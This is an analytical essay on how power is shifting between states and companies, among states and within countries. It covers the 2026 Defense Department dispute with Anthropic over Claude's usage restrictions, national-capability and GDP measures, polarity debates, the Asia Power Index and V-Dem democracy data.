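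Although corporate tax rates have fallen, receipts in OECD countries rose from an average of about 2 per cent of GDP in 1965 to about 4 per cent in 2022, because profits grew, more businesses incorporated and governments closed exemptions. Companies seem to have gained bargaining power over the rate, since they can threaten to report their profits elsewhere, but this has not left governments short of money.

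Governments have tried to limit this competition by agreeing on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinationals. In June 2025, however, the G7 group of rich democracies agreed to exempt American-owned multinationals from the tax's main rules after pressure from Washington. American companies benefited, but through their own government's power over other governments.

The shift towards business is clearest in research funding. The US federal government paid for 67 per cent of the country's research and development in 1964, at the height of the space race, and about 18 per cent in 2022, while business's share rose from under a third to about three quarters. Federal research spending is higher than in 1964 even after inflation, but companies' spending grew much faster. The federal government is still the largest funder of basic research, paying for about 40 per cent of it. But companies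 now decide what most American researchers work on, and they employ the people who understand the results. The government buys its most capable AI models from companies, whereas it owned the laboratories that designed its nuclear weapons.

### Does lobbying work?

Companies can also try to influence the state's decisions directly. According to OpenSecrets, a group that compiles official disclosures, spending on federal lobbying in the United States rose from about $1.45 billion in 1998 to $4.4 billion in 2024. Most of the money came from business. As a share of GDP, however, lobbying spending barely changed over that period, moving from 0.016 per cent to 0.015 per cent.

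Even these small sums can be very profitable. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz studied a temporary tax cut that Congress granted in 2004 on profits brought home from abroad. Companies that lobbied for it saved more than $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying. But Congress might have passed some version of the cut anyway, in which case not all of the saving came from lobbying.

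Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors followed 98 issues on which people lobbied in Washington between 1999 and 2002. They found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success, largely because current policy usually survived, whoever opposed it. Karam Kang's study of energy legislation in 2007 and 2008 helps to reconcile these results. Lobbying only very slightly changed the probability that a policy would pass, but the policies were worth so much to the companies that their average return on lobbying was over 130 per cent. A profitable lobbying campaign is therefore weak evidence that companies control policy. The studies also provide little evidence about influence that never appears in a disclosure, such as a minister's fear that a large employer will leave.

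### Dependence in both directions

Singh and Reuel think much of the literature wrongly treats states and AI companies as opponents in a zero-sum contest. They define power as the ability to influence, constrain or enable the other side, and divide the relationship into four modes, illustrating each with a case.

| Mode | Some of the means | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The state strengthens companies | Subsidies, research grants, protection from antitrust law, priority access to chips and energy | US deregulation and the Stargate data-centre project in 2025 |
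| The state weakens companies | Fines, audits, export controls, refusal of electricity or computing | The European Union's digital and AI laws |
| Companies strengthen the state | Surveillance, military tools, propaganda, economic growth | The AI developer DeepSeek in China |
| Companies weaken the state | Threats to relocate, lobbying, secrecy about models | Meta's social networks in the United States and Russia |

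The table shows that a state and a company can both gain while others lose, so simply ranking states against companies can mislead. DeepSeek's models, which government services have adopted, censor topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive. The company gets customers and the state gets a tool for controlling information, to the detriment of citizens.

But the modes give only the direction of an action, not its size, and Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no quantitative measure. Their cases also don't fit neatly into single modes. Meta's networks allowed Russians to read news that their government wanted to suppress, but in 2022 Russia banned Facebook and Instagram. In the United States, Russian operatives used Meta's platforms to interfere in an election, which looks more like one state using a company against another than a company gaining power over a state.

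When a company and a government depend on each other, their relative power depends partly on which could more easily do without the other. The US Defense Department buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a 2022 contract worth up to $9 billion. Governments also rely on SpaceX for rocket launches and satellite communications, including in war. In June 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's contracts. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, responded that he would retire the Dragon capsule, then the only American craft regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours, and the government kept its contracts, because each side had too much to lose.

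Companies depend on operating licences, planning permission and export permits that only states can grant. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, and Nvidia, which had designed the chip to comply with earlier export controls, wrote off $4.5 billion. Singh and Reuel add that governments could cut AI companies off from state-backed electricity grids. Forecasters expect data centres' demand for electricity to more than double by 2030. A threat to cut off power is more credible where the state owns the grid than where private utilities do, but carrying it out would hurt a government that wants AI investment.

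A state can usually do more damage to a company than the company can do to it, at least in the company's home country. But being able to damage a company doesn't mean the state can make it obey. If only a few companies can make something the state wants, destroying one of them won't supply it.

### The Department of Defense and Anthropic

This distinction became important in 2026, when the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to change the terms on which it used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The undisputed facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to drop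 all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude, so it might never have known if officials had broken the terms. It also had no technical way to alter or switch off a model after delivery.

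On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and exclude it from government work. Alternatively, he said, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

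Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for departments such as Defense. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon and Google, which both hold military contracts, to stop selling Anthropic the computing capacity it runs on. Yet on 4 March, a day after the formal decision, the Defense Department's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, was still sending the company draft contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

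The department had used two different laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts, and it got opposite results:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them in public and had denied it a fair hearing. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that definition.
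- In Washington, the federal appeals court known as the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the department's other exclusion order on 8 April, and on 25 September it upheld that order by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive.

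The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two courts were partly concerned with different periods. Lin emphasised that Anthropic had no control over Claude once the department had it, while the appeals judges worried about what the company might build into Claude beforehand. According to Lin's order, a developer can't update a delivered model like ordinary software and must train a new one to replace it. A military that wants the best available model therefore has to keep getting new ones from the developer. This is probably the company's main source of leverage, and it weakens if another developer's model is nearly as good.

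On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

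For now, the department may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Lin's decision still prevents officials from enforcing Trump's order or Hegseth's wider boycott. On 20 November Michael said the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The same article cites a CNBC report that the military had used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

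Neither side exercised power in Dahl's sense, which would have meant making the other do what it would not otherwise have done. The department could not make Anthropic drop its two restrictions, and it never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act. Anthropic could not make the department buy Claude on its terms, and Lin stressed that officials remained free to choose another supplier. But the department could do without Anthropic only because other companies were willing to sell to it. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

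Those vendors may not be as compliant as he suggested. OpenAI says its contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those clauses are as strict as Anthropic's, the department has accepted terms from OpenAI that it called a threat to national security when they came from Anthropic. It is hard to tell without the full contracts. In November, Michael described Anthropic's terms more broadly, saying they forbade battlefield management and weapons development, but Lin's account of the negotiations includes only the two restrictions.

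The government had more power to punish Anthropic than to compel it, and the courts, rather than the company's wealth, have done most to limit the power to punish. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. It nevertheless raised about $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. The government had argued earlier that the company's rising valuation showed it had suffered little harm. Lin replied that the rise reflected her own order suspending the measures. That seems right, because investors never saw what the boycott would have done.

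People disagree about what a democratic government should be able to demand of companies. The department's supporters worry that unelected executives could decide how the military fights. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), speaking for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over its lawful military uses.

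Seventeen former national security officials see the greater danger in the government's response. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that the appeals ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor". Both concerns are reasonable, but cancelling the contract would have addressed the department's concern. The wider boycott went much further, and is the part of the response most likely to make other companies afraid to refuse.

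### A voluntary accord and a power to fine

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals ruling, Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and the government cannot enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

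The accord is a promise without legal force, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law. The government can still apply pressure in other ways, such as through contracts and export permits, and after Anthropic's experience a company might well keep its promise for fear of them. But that pressure depends on what the president wants at the time, and he could also use it for purposes unrelated to the accord.

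Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and require a provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. If a provider breaks the rules or refuses these demands, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, but it can't opt out of the Act. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, and the Act still applies to it.

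The maximum fine is a poor guide to what companies will pay. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, but the first one under it, against Musk's social network X in December 2025, was €120 million. A provider can also keep a new model out of Europe, which loses it European customers and leaves Europeans without the model. The Commission's leverage therefore depends on how much the company values the market and how much European businesses need the product.

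American companies may also have their own government's support. In December 2025, the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's digital rules, from entering the country. It accused him and four others of trying to coerce American platforms into censorship. A large EU fine on an American AI developer could therefore turn into a dispute between the EU and the United States, in which the company's own resources would matter less than the trade and security ties between the two.

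## Is power more evenly spread among states than before?

Power is more evenly divided between the two strongest states than it was thirty years ago, because China has closed much of its gap with the United States. Power has spread much less to other states. How close the two leaders are depends on whether a measure gives more weight to population size or to wealth per person, and people disagree about whether the world has one leading power, two or several partly because they use different measures.

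### People, steel and soldiers

Political scientists who compare states over long periods mostly use the composite index of national capability (CINC). It comes from the Correlates of War Project, a research programme on the causes of war. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers the years 1816 to 2022 and has six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. For each component, the researchers add up the total for all states in a given year and calculate each state's share of it. The CINC score is the average of the six shares. If $x_{i,c}$ is the amount of component $c$ that state $i$ has, then

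$$CINC_i = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c=1}^{6}\frac{x_{i,c}}{\sum_j x_{j,c}}$$

A state with a score of 1 would have all the people, steel and soldiers in the world. China has the highest score today, well above that of the United States. A rough reconstruction for 2022, using public statistics in place of the project's own data, shows why:

| Approximate share of world total, 2022 (%) | China | United States |
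|---|---|---|
| Population | 18 | 4 |
| Urban population | 20 | 6 |
| Iron and steel | 54 | 4 |
| Energy consumption | 26 | 16 |
| Military personnel | 10 | 7 |
| Military spending | 13 | 39 |
| Average | 23.5 | 12.7 |

The United States leads on only one of the six components, and steel alone accounts for more than a third of China's score. Without steel, China would average about 17 and the United States about 14. Without steel and the two population counts, the United States would lead by about 21 to 16. Steel was a reasonable sign of industrial strength when it went into railways and battleships, but much of China's steel went into a housing boom, and steel output is a poor guide to a country's ability to make semiconductors.

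Another reason to doubt the ranking is that the CINC index put the Soviet Union ahead of the United States for most of the 1970s and 1980s, shortly before the Soviet state collapsed. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* adds that the US Navy was still operating in disputed parts of the South China Sea more than a decade after China had supposedly caught up. The article concludes that the index either underrates the United States or overrates China and the Soviet Union. The naval example is weaker evidence than the Soviet one, because China may have chosen not to fight over passing ships.

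The scores are also sensitive to errors. An older version of the data listed 15.2 million Russian military personnel in 2000 instead of about 1 million. According to the Correlates of War Project, correcting that typing mistake cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

The index shows power becoming less concentrated during the 19th century, more concentrated by 1945 and less concentrated since then, as measured by the largest state's share. Britain had about 34 per cent of the world's capabilities in 1816. By 1900 the United States had about 19 per cent and Britain about 18. The American share was about 38 per cent in 1945, when most other industrial countries were in ruins. No state has ever scored higher, according to peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, the documentation for a software package that handles these data. In 2012 China had about 22 per cent and the United States about 14.

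The American share alone implies an effective number of fewer than seven equal-sized powers in 1945. The five largest shares imply between 11 and 13 in 2012. Capabilities were therefore much more dispersed in 2012 than at the end of the Second World War, but starting from 1945 exaggerates the longer-term change. The top two states together had about 36 per cent in 2012, almost the same as in 1900.

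Some of the dispersal also comes from counting more states. The project counted only 23 in 1816, and it did not include China, then the world's most populous country, until 1860. Britain's third of the world is therefore a third of the total for a mostly European group of states. When India became independent in 1947, the project added its population to the world total, so every other state's share of world population fell even though none of their populations had shrunk.

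### Two ways of pricing an economy

GDP avoids the problem of choosing and weighting components because it weights output by price. But economists can convert a country's output into dollars in two ways. One uses market exchange rates, the rates at which banks trade currencies. The other uses purchasing-power parity (PPP), the rate at which the same basket of goods would cost the same in both countries. If a haircut costs $30 in Chicago and the equivalent of $10 in Chengdu, the Chengdu haircut adds $10 to China's GDP at market rates and $30 at PPP.

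Measuring output at purchasing power parity (PPP) instead of market exchange rates puts China ahead of the United States. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that in 2025 the United States produced about 26 per cent of world output at market rates and China about 17 per cent. At PPP, China produced about 20 per cent and the United States about 15. India's share was less than 4 per cent at market rates and more than twice that at PPP.

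Both conversions are useful. A state pays market rates for oil, imported chips and foreign weapons, and for aid and loans meant to win friends abroad, but it pays its own soldiers and shipbuilders local wages. PPP therefore better measures what a state can do with domestic labour, while market rates better measure what it can buy from others. Advanced weapons need both domestic labour and foreign goods, so China's military potential probably lies between the two estimates.

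The two conversions also give different results for recent years. China's GDP at market rates was about 6 per cent of America's in 1990 and about three quarters of it in 2021, but by 2025 it had fallen to a little over 60 per cent. China's economy grew faster than America's over those four years, but the yuan weakened and American prices rose much more than Chinese ones. At PPP, China overtook the United States in the mid-2010s and its lead has kept growing.

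Changes in how economies are measured can also affect comparisons between states. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, attributed India's lower relative GDP in 2026 to a weaker rupee and "a structural change in how the International Monetary Fund measures economies", as quoted in Yadav (2026), *India's influence in Asia rises; US-China gap narrows*.

### Beckley's objection

Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, thinks GDP and the CINC measure the wrong thing because they are gross measures, which count everything a country produces or owns without deducting what it needs to keep its people alive and its territory under control. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), he proposed measuring net resources by subtracting a country's liabilities from its assets. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholarly discussion of his book on American power, quotes him describing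 what GDP leaves out: "the costs countries pay to police, protect and provide services for their people". These costs rise with population, so gross measures overstate the power of poor, populous countries such as China and India.

Nobody has kept full accounts of these costs for many countries over two centuries. Beckley therefore uses a proxy, GDP multiplied by GDP per head. If $Y$ is GDP and $P$ is population,

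$$\text{net resources} \approx Y \times \frac{Y}{P} = \frac{Y^2}{P}$$

Take two invented states. A has 100 million people who produce $10,000 each, and B has 20 million who produce $40,000 each.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 million | 20 million |
| GDP per head | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| GDP | $1,000 billion | $800 billion |
| GDP × GDP per head (A = 1) | 1 | 3.2 |
| GDP left if each person costs $6,000 | $400 billion | $680 billion |
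| GDP left if each person costs $2,000 | $800 billion | $760 billion |

State A has the larger GDP, but State B scores more than three times as high on the proxy. If we subtract the costs directly, the result depends on how high they are. If feeding, policing and defending each person costs $6,000 a year, B has more left over, though its lead is smaller than the proxy suggests. If it costs $2,000, A has more left over. The two are equal at $2,500. The proxy therefore relies on a guess about these costs, and it can rank two states wrongly if the costs are low.

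Under this measure, adding people to a country also lowers its score whenever they produce less than half the national average, even if they produce far more than they consume. A rich state that peacefully absorbed a poorer province could therefore score lower despite having more money and more soldiers.

Beckley defends the proxy mainly on the grounds that it predicts well who won past conflicts. InDepthNews' *The secret of greatness lies in net resources* gives his example of the war between China and Japan from 1937 to 1939. China had the larger population, a sizeable GDP and a big army, but Japan was much more efficient and had more net resources. Japan took China's coast and main cities but could not make the Chinese government surrender, so even this case only partly supports him. Still, his approach explains better than the gross measures why huge, poor empires so often lost to smaller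 industrial states in the 19th century.

On the IMF's figures for 2025, Beckley's measure puts the United States at about ten times China's level at market exchange rates but only a little over twice its level at PPP, so the choice of prices matters at least as much here as it does for GDP. In 1990, the American figure was more than a thousand times China's at market rates. The measure is good evidence that the United States is still ahead, but it also shows that China has been catching up very quickly over the whole period since 1990.

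His more recent comments suggest a weaker link between net resources and power. He told Tufts Now (2026) that the United States has "a major weakness" in turning its latent advantages into "mobilized hard assets on the ground". Money left over after a country meets its basic costs can go to ships or to private consumption, so a state with a smaller surplus may be stronger in a war if it can direct a larger share to its armed forces.

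### One pole, two or many?

Scholars of international relations describe a system by its polarity, the number of states in the top rank. A unipolar system has one such state, a bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has three or more. Few dispute that the United States was the only state in the top rank in the 1990s.

Brooks and Wohlforth (2016), in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century*, argue that the United States was still the only superpower and would remain so for a long time. They call the usual way of assessing shifts in power "irreparably flawed" because it relies on polarity, and a state can rise a long way without changing the number of poles. They put China in a class of its own, above the other great powers but below the United States. They rely more on evidence about technology and arms than about economic output. Earlier challengers such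 as imperial Germany were about as technologically advanced as the leading state, while China started far behind. Modern weapons also take decades to develop, so a state can no longer turn a large economy into a first-rate military in a few years.

In their 2023 essay *The Myth of Multipolarity*, the same two scholars added that American firms earned about 53 per cent of the world's profits in high-technology industries, while no other country's firms earned even 10 per cent. However, this measures who gets the income from technology, and a state might care more about whether it can make the technology itself. China's position has also improved since they first made their argument in 2016, which weakens the part that depends on its technological backwardness.

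Lind (2024) argues that the system is bipolar again. On this view, China does not have to equal the United States for this to be true, because past great powers often lagged well behind the leader of their day. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that Soviet GDP was never much above 45 per cent of America's at comparable prices, yet hardly anyone denies that the Cold War was bipolar. China's GDP is about a third larger than America's at purchasing power parity. Brooks and Wohlforth could reply that the Soviet Union matched the United States in the weapons that mattered most at the time, while China does not yet match it in all of the most important weapons.

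Those who call the system multipolar tend to cite how states behave. Gulf News' *Asia's power map is shifting beyond a US–China contest* describes Asia's hierarchy as "more dispersed and contested", with countries outside the top two acting more independently than at any time since the Cold War. There is plenty of evidence that they do. CNA's *The US-China power gap is narrowing in Asia* (2026) reports that Vietnam bought more than 40 per cent of its imports from China in the first ten months of 2026 and sent nearly a third of its exports to the United States. Some Asian governments that have lost confidence in American protection are building defence ties with one another instead of turning to Beijing.

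But a state can have more freedom of choice without becoming a pole. Vietnam has room to bargain because two rivals compete for its trade. The Cold War system was still bipolar even though India, Egypt and Yugoslavia refused to join either bloc.

Whether the world has one pole or two depends mostly on how much power a state needs to count as a pole, and better data won't settle that. The claim that the world is multipolar is easier to check, because it requires a third state whose power is somewhere near the second's. India has more than half the American share on the CINC and on GDP at PPP, which gives the claim some support, but these measures also favor populous states most. By Beckley's proxy, India has less than a tenth of the American figure, even at PPP. Russia has about as many nuclear warheads as the United States, but its economy is about a twelfth as large at market exchange rates.

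### The Lowy Institute's scores for Asia

The Lowy Institute's yearly index includes influence as well as resources. *Asia Power Index 2025 Key Findings Report* (Patton and Sato, 2025) rates 27 countries and territories on 131 indicators, grouped into eight measures. Four cover resources (economic capability, military capability, resilience and future resources) and four cover influence (economic relationships, defence networks, diplomatic influence and cultural influence). A country's overall score is a weighted average of the eight, out of 100. The index uses GDP at PPP and takes some data from expert surveys.

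The Tribune's *India pips Japan in Asia power index, ranks third* reported the 2024 scores, and the Lowy Institute's *Asia Power Index* (2025) gives the 2025 scores. The newest edition of the index came out in November 2026.

| Overall score | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 81.7 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| China | 72.7 | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| India | 39.1 | 40.0 | 40.5 |
| Japan | 38.9 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
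| Russia | 31.1 | 32.1 | 32.2 |
| US lead over China | 9.0 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| China's lead over India | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.1 |

The American lead over China is the smallest since the index began in 2018. Jack Sato, who co-wrote the 2026 report, told CNA that it was "the US' race to lose more than China's to win". About three quarters of the narrowing since 2024 came from the fall in the American score, and the rest from the rise in China's.

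Much of the latest American decline was diplomatic. *United States stumbles* (Marston and Sato, 2026) reports that the US score for diplomatic influence fell by 6 points to 76.7, the largest drop on record, after the war with Iran, new tariffs and withdrawals from international bodies. Its score for voting in line with Asian countries at the United Nations fell by 36.6 points. Experts' opinions of President Trump's leadership had a large effect on the diplomatic influence score, and a new president could reverse some of that effect more quickly than a country could replace a lost fleet or industry.

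The resource scores have changed too. According to the 2025 report, the American lead in military capability had already shrunk by a third since 2017. *China narrows US lead in Asia power index* (Shen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, cites the new report's finding that the Iran war reduced that lead further by using up weapons stockpiles and drawing American forces to the Middle East. The United States and China are now almost level in economic capability, at 86.7 and 86.1. In economic relationships, which measures trade and investment ties within the region, China leads by 91.8 to 58.

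The index covers Asia, where China's forces are at home and America's are far from home, so it probably understates the American lead worldwide. Because the scores are ratings rather than shares, it makes no sense to calculate an HHI from them or to say that India has half the power of the United States.

They are still useful for seeing how close countries are in power. Patton and Sato describe a "bipolar distribution of power in Asia", and in 2026 no country scored between India's 40.5 and China's 73.6. Khan (2026) points out in *India closes gap with China in 2026 Asia Power Index* that the gap between the two is the smallest since 2018. But it shrank by only 0.6 points in a year, and at that pace India would need about 55 years to catch up.

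### Convergence at the top or dispersal to everyone?

If China gains on the United States, the top two powers become more equal, which is convergence. If both lose ground to dozens of other countries, power disperses. Either change could make the United States less dominant, but dispersal leaves many more states able to shape events. The top two's combined share of power helps distinguish the changes, because dispersal must reduce it while convergence can leave it the same.

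At market exchange rates, the world's two largest economies produced about the same share of world output in 2025 as in 1995, despite rapid growth in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The United States and Japan, then the two largest, produced about 40 per cent in 1990 and about 43 per cent in 1995, when the yen was at a record high. The United States and China produced about 43 per cent in 2025.

The large losses in share of world output were among America's rich allies. Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada produced about 41 per cent of world output in 1995 and about 18 per cent in 2025. Of the 23 points they lost, China gained about 14 and the United States one or two. The other seven or eight went to the rest of the world, with India gaining the most. The strong yen in 1995 exaggerates the allies' losses, but measuring from 1990 gives much the same result.

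The data support convergence between the top two countries much more than dispersal to everyone else. Among the rest, some power has shifted from a few rich countries to many developing ones, and this shift is larger when GDP is measured at purchasing power parity. It has made India, Indonesia and Brazil more important, but none of them is close to the top two. GDP also understates the change at the top, because Japan in 1995 was an American ally that relied on American protection, while China is a rival with its own nuclear weapons.

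Counting the European Union as one state would change the answer. Its members together produce about 18 per cent of world output at market rates, slightly more than China, so the world would have three economic poles. That is a fair description of trade policy, where the EU negotiates as a single body. But the EU has no army of its own, and any one of its 27 governments can usually block a common foreign policy.

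## Is power within countries passing to fewer people?

In many countries, fewer people control the government than twenty years ago, mainly because elected leaders have weakened the courts, legislatures and news media that used to restrain them. Political scientists disagree about how widespread this is. The largest dataset on democracy shows that democracy has declined globally since the early 2000s, but it relies on experts' judgement, and measures that need less judgement show little change. This trend is separate from the spread of power among states.

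### How experts' ratings become a score

The dataset comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Specialists on each country answer questions such as how much its government censors the media, usually on a scale from 0 to 4. Typically, at least five specialists answer each question independently.

Experts who agree about the facts can still give different ratings, because one expert's "somewhat" may be another's "weakly" (V-Dem 2018). V-Dem therefore uses a statistical model to estimate where each expert draws the line between one rating and the next. According to V-Dem's description of its methods, the model compares experts who have rated the same countries, real or invented, and gives more weight to the reliable ones. It produces a best estimate and a range of uncertainty.

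This corrects for differences between experts, but a bias they all share is much harder to detect. If every expert becomes stricter in the same year, the ratings fall as they would if democracy had declined.

V-Dem then combines the ratings into indices that run from 0 to 1. The electoral democracy index, $E$, covers elections, the right to vote, and freedom of speech and association. The liberal component, $L$, covers civil liberties and the limits that courts and legislatures place on the government. The liberal democracy index (LDI) combines the two:

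$$LDI = 0.25\,E^{1.585} + 0.25\,L + 0.5\,E^{1.585}L$$

The last term raises the scores of countries that have both. A country with perfect elections ($E = 1$) and no limits on its government ($L = 0$) would score only 0.25.

### A decline after a long rise

In 1900 most people lived in colonies or under monarchs, and New Zealand was the only self-governing country where women could vote in national elections. Democracy has since spread in three waves, with reversals in between. V-Dem counts 36 democracies in 1975, 95 at the peak in 2016 and 87 in 2025.

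Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, describe what has happened over the last twenty years.

| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries moving towards autocracy | 12 | 44 |
| Countries moving towards democracy | 27 | 18 |
| Share of world population in countries moving towards autocracy (%) | 9 | 41 |
| Share of world population in autocracies (%) | 50 | 74 |

A country counts as moving towards autocracy if small yearly falls in its electoral index add up to more than 0.1. The number of such countries fell from 50 in 2021 to 44 in 2025. Some countries, including Russia and Turkey, left the list because their leaders had finished establishing a stable autocracy, so the lower number doesn't necessarily mean that the worst is over.

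Roughly three quarters of the increase in the last row comes from India, which has about 18 per cent of the world's people and was reclassified as an autocracy in the late 2010s. Well over half of the people counted as living in autocracies are in countries that still hold multiparty elections, though not free and fair ones.

The decline is larger when countries are weighted by population. The unweighted average LDI is 10 per cent below its 2012 peak and back at its 1995 level, while the population-weighted average is 30 per cent below its 2003 peak and back at its 1978 level. Nord and colleagues emphasise the population-weighted figure, while V-Dem's steering committee points out that most countries are about as democratic as they were in 2015. Both descriptions are accurate, because the decline has been steepest in a minority of countries that includes some very populous ones.

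Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, argues that the current wave of autocratisation is longer, wider and deeper than the one in the 1930s. However, the world had far fewer democracies to lose in the 1930s, and it is still much more democratic today than it was then.

Between 2015 and 2025, freedom of expression declined in more countries than the rule of law or legislatures' constraints on the executive did. Freedom of expression declined in 44 countries and improved in 11. The rule of law declined in 22 and improved in seven, and legislatures' constraints weakened in 21 and strengthened in four. Nord and colleagues note that freedom of expression often declines first when a country becomes more autocratic, so courts and legislatures in some of the 44 countries may weaken later.

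### Executive aggrandisement

In 2016 the political scientist Nancy Bermeo used the term "executive aggrandisement" to describe how elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one by one. No single step ends democracy, and many are legal because a friendly legislature or court approves them. This makes it hard for opponents to decide when to resist.

El Salvador is a clear example. President Nayib Bukele won a free election in 2019. In 2021 his party gained control of the legislature and replaced the judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. The new judges allowed him to run again despite a ban on immediate re-election, and he won a second term in 2024. In 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits.

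Of the previously stable countries on V-Dem's current list, Hungary has declined the most. Its Liberal Democracy Index score fell by 0.45 between 2009 and 2025, as Viktor Orbán's government removed checks on its own power and restricted the press.

The United States lost 0.18 points in 2025. A comparable decline took more than four years under Orbán and about a decade under Narendra Modi in India. V-Dem's score for legislative constraints on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest in over a century. Congress passed 49 laws that year, mostly on minor matters, while President Trump signed 225 executive orders and repeatedly cancelled or redirected spending that Congress had approved. The score for judicial constraints fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84, and as the Anthropic case showed, judges still sometimes block the administration. But when the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's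 tariffs in early 2026, he imposed a new one under a different law.

These American figures are uncertain. V-Dem's 2025 score of 0.57 has a range of 0.51 to 0.62, which covers only the middle 68 per cent of the model's estimates. The ratings of elections still describe the 2024 vote, because V-Dem's experts reassess them only in election years. Freedom House, a pro-democracy organisation in Washington, reported a much smaller decline. According to Pew Research Center, its American score fell by three points in 2025, to 81 out of 100.

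A country can also become less democratic without power passing to one leader. Peru's LDI score has fallen by 0.20 since 2020, but the country has had seven presidents in that time, only one of them directly elected to the post. Some scholars blame the legislature, which has weakened other institutions and removed several presidents.

### Personal rule and coups

V-Dem's indices compare democracies with autocracies, but autocracies also differ in how many people share power. A ruling party's committee or a group of generals can overrule a dictator, or replace him. *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, uses eight indicators to measure how far dictators had escaped such control between 1946 and 2010. The indicators include whether the dictator personally controls the security services, chooses the party's leaders and has created an armed force loyal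 to himself.

Their explanation is that most dictators come to power with colleagues who could remove them, but if those colleagues are divided, the dictator can buy off some and exclude others. Each power he gains makes the next easier to take, since fewer people are left who could stop him. China's leaders shared power more widely after Mao's death in 1976, but Xi Jinping has reversed much of this, and in 2018 the legislature removed the two-term limit on his presidency.

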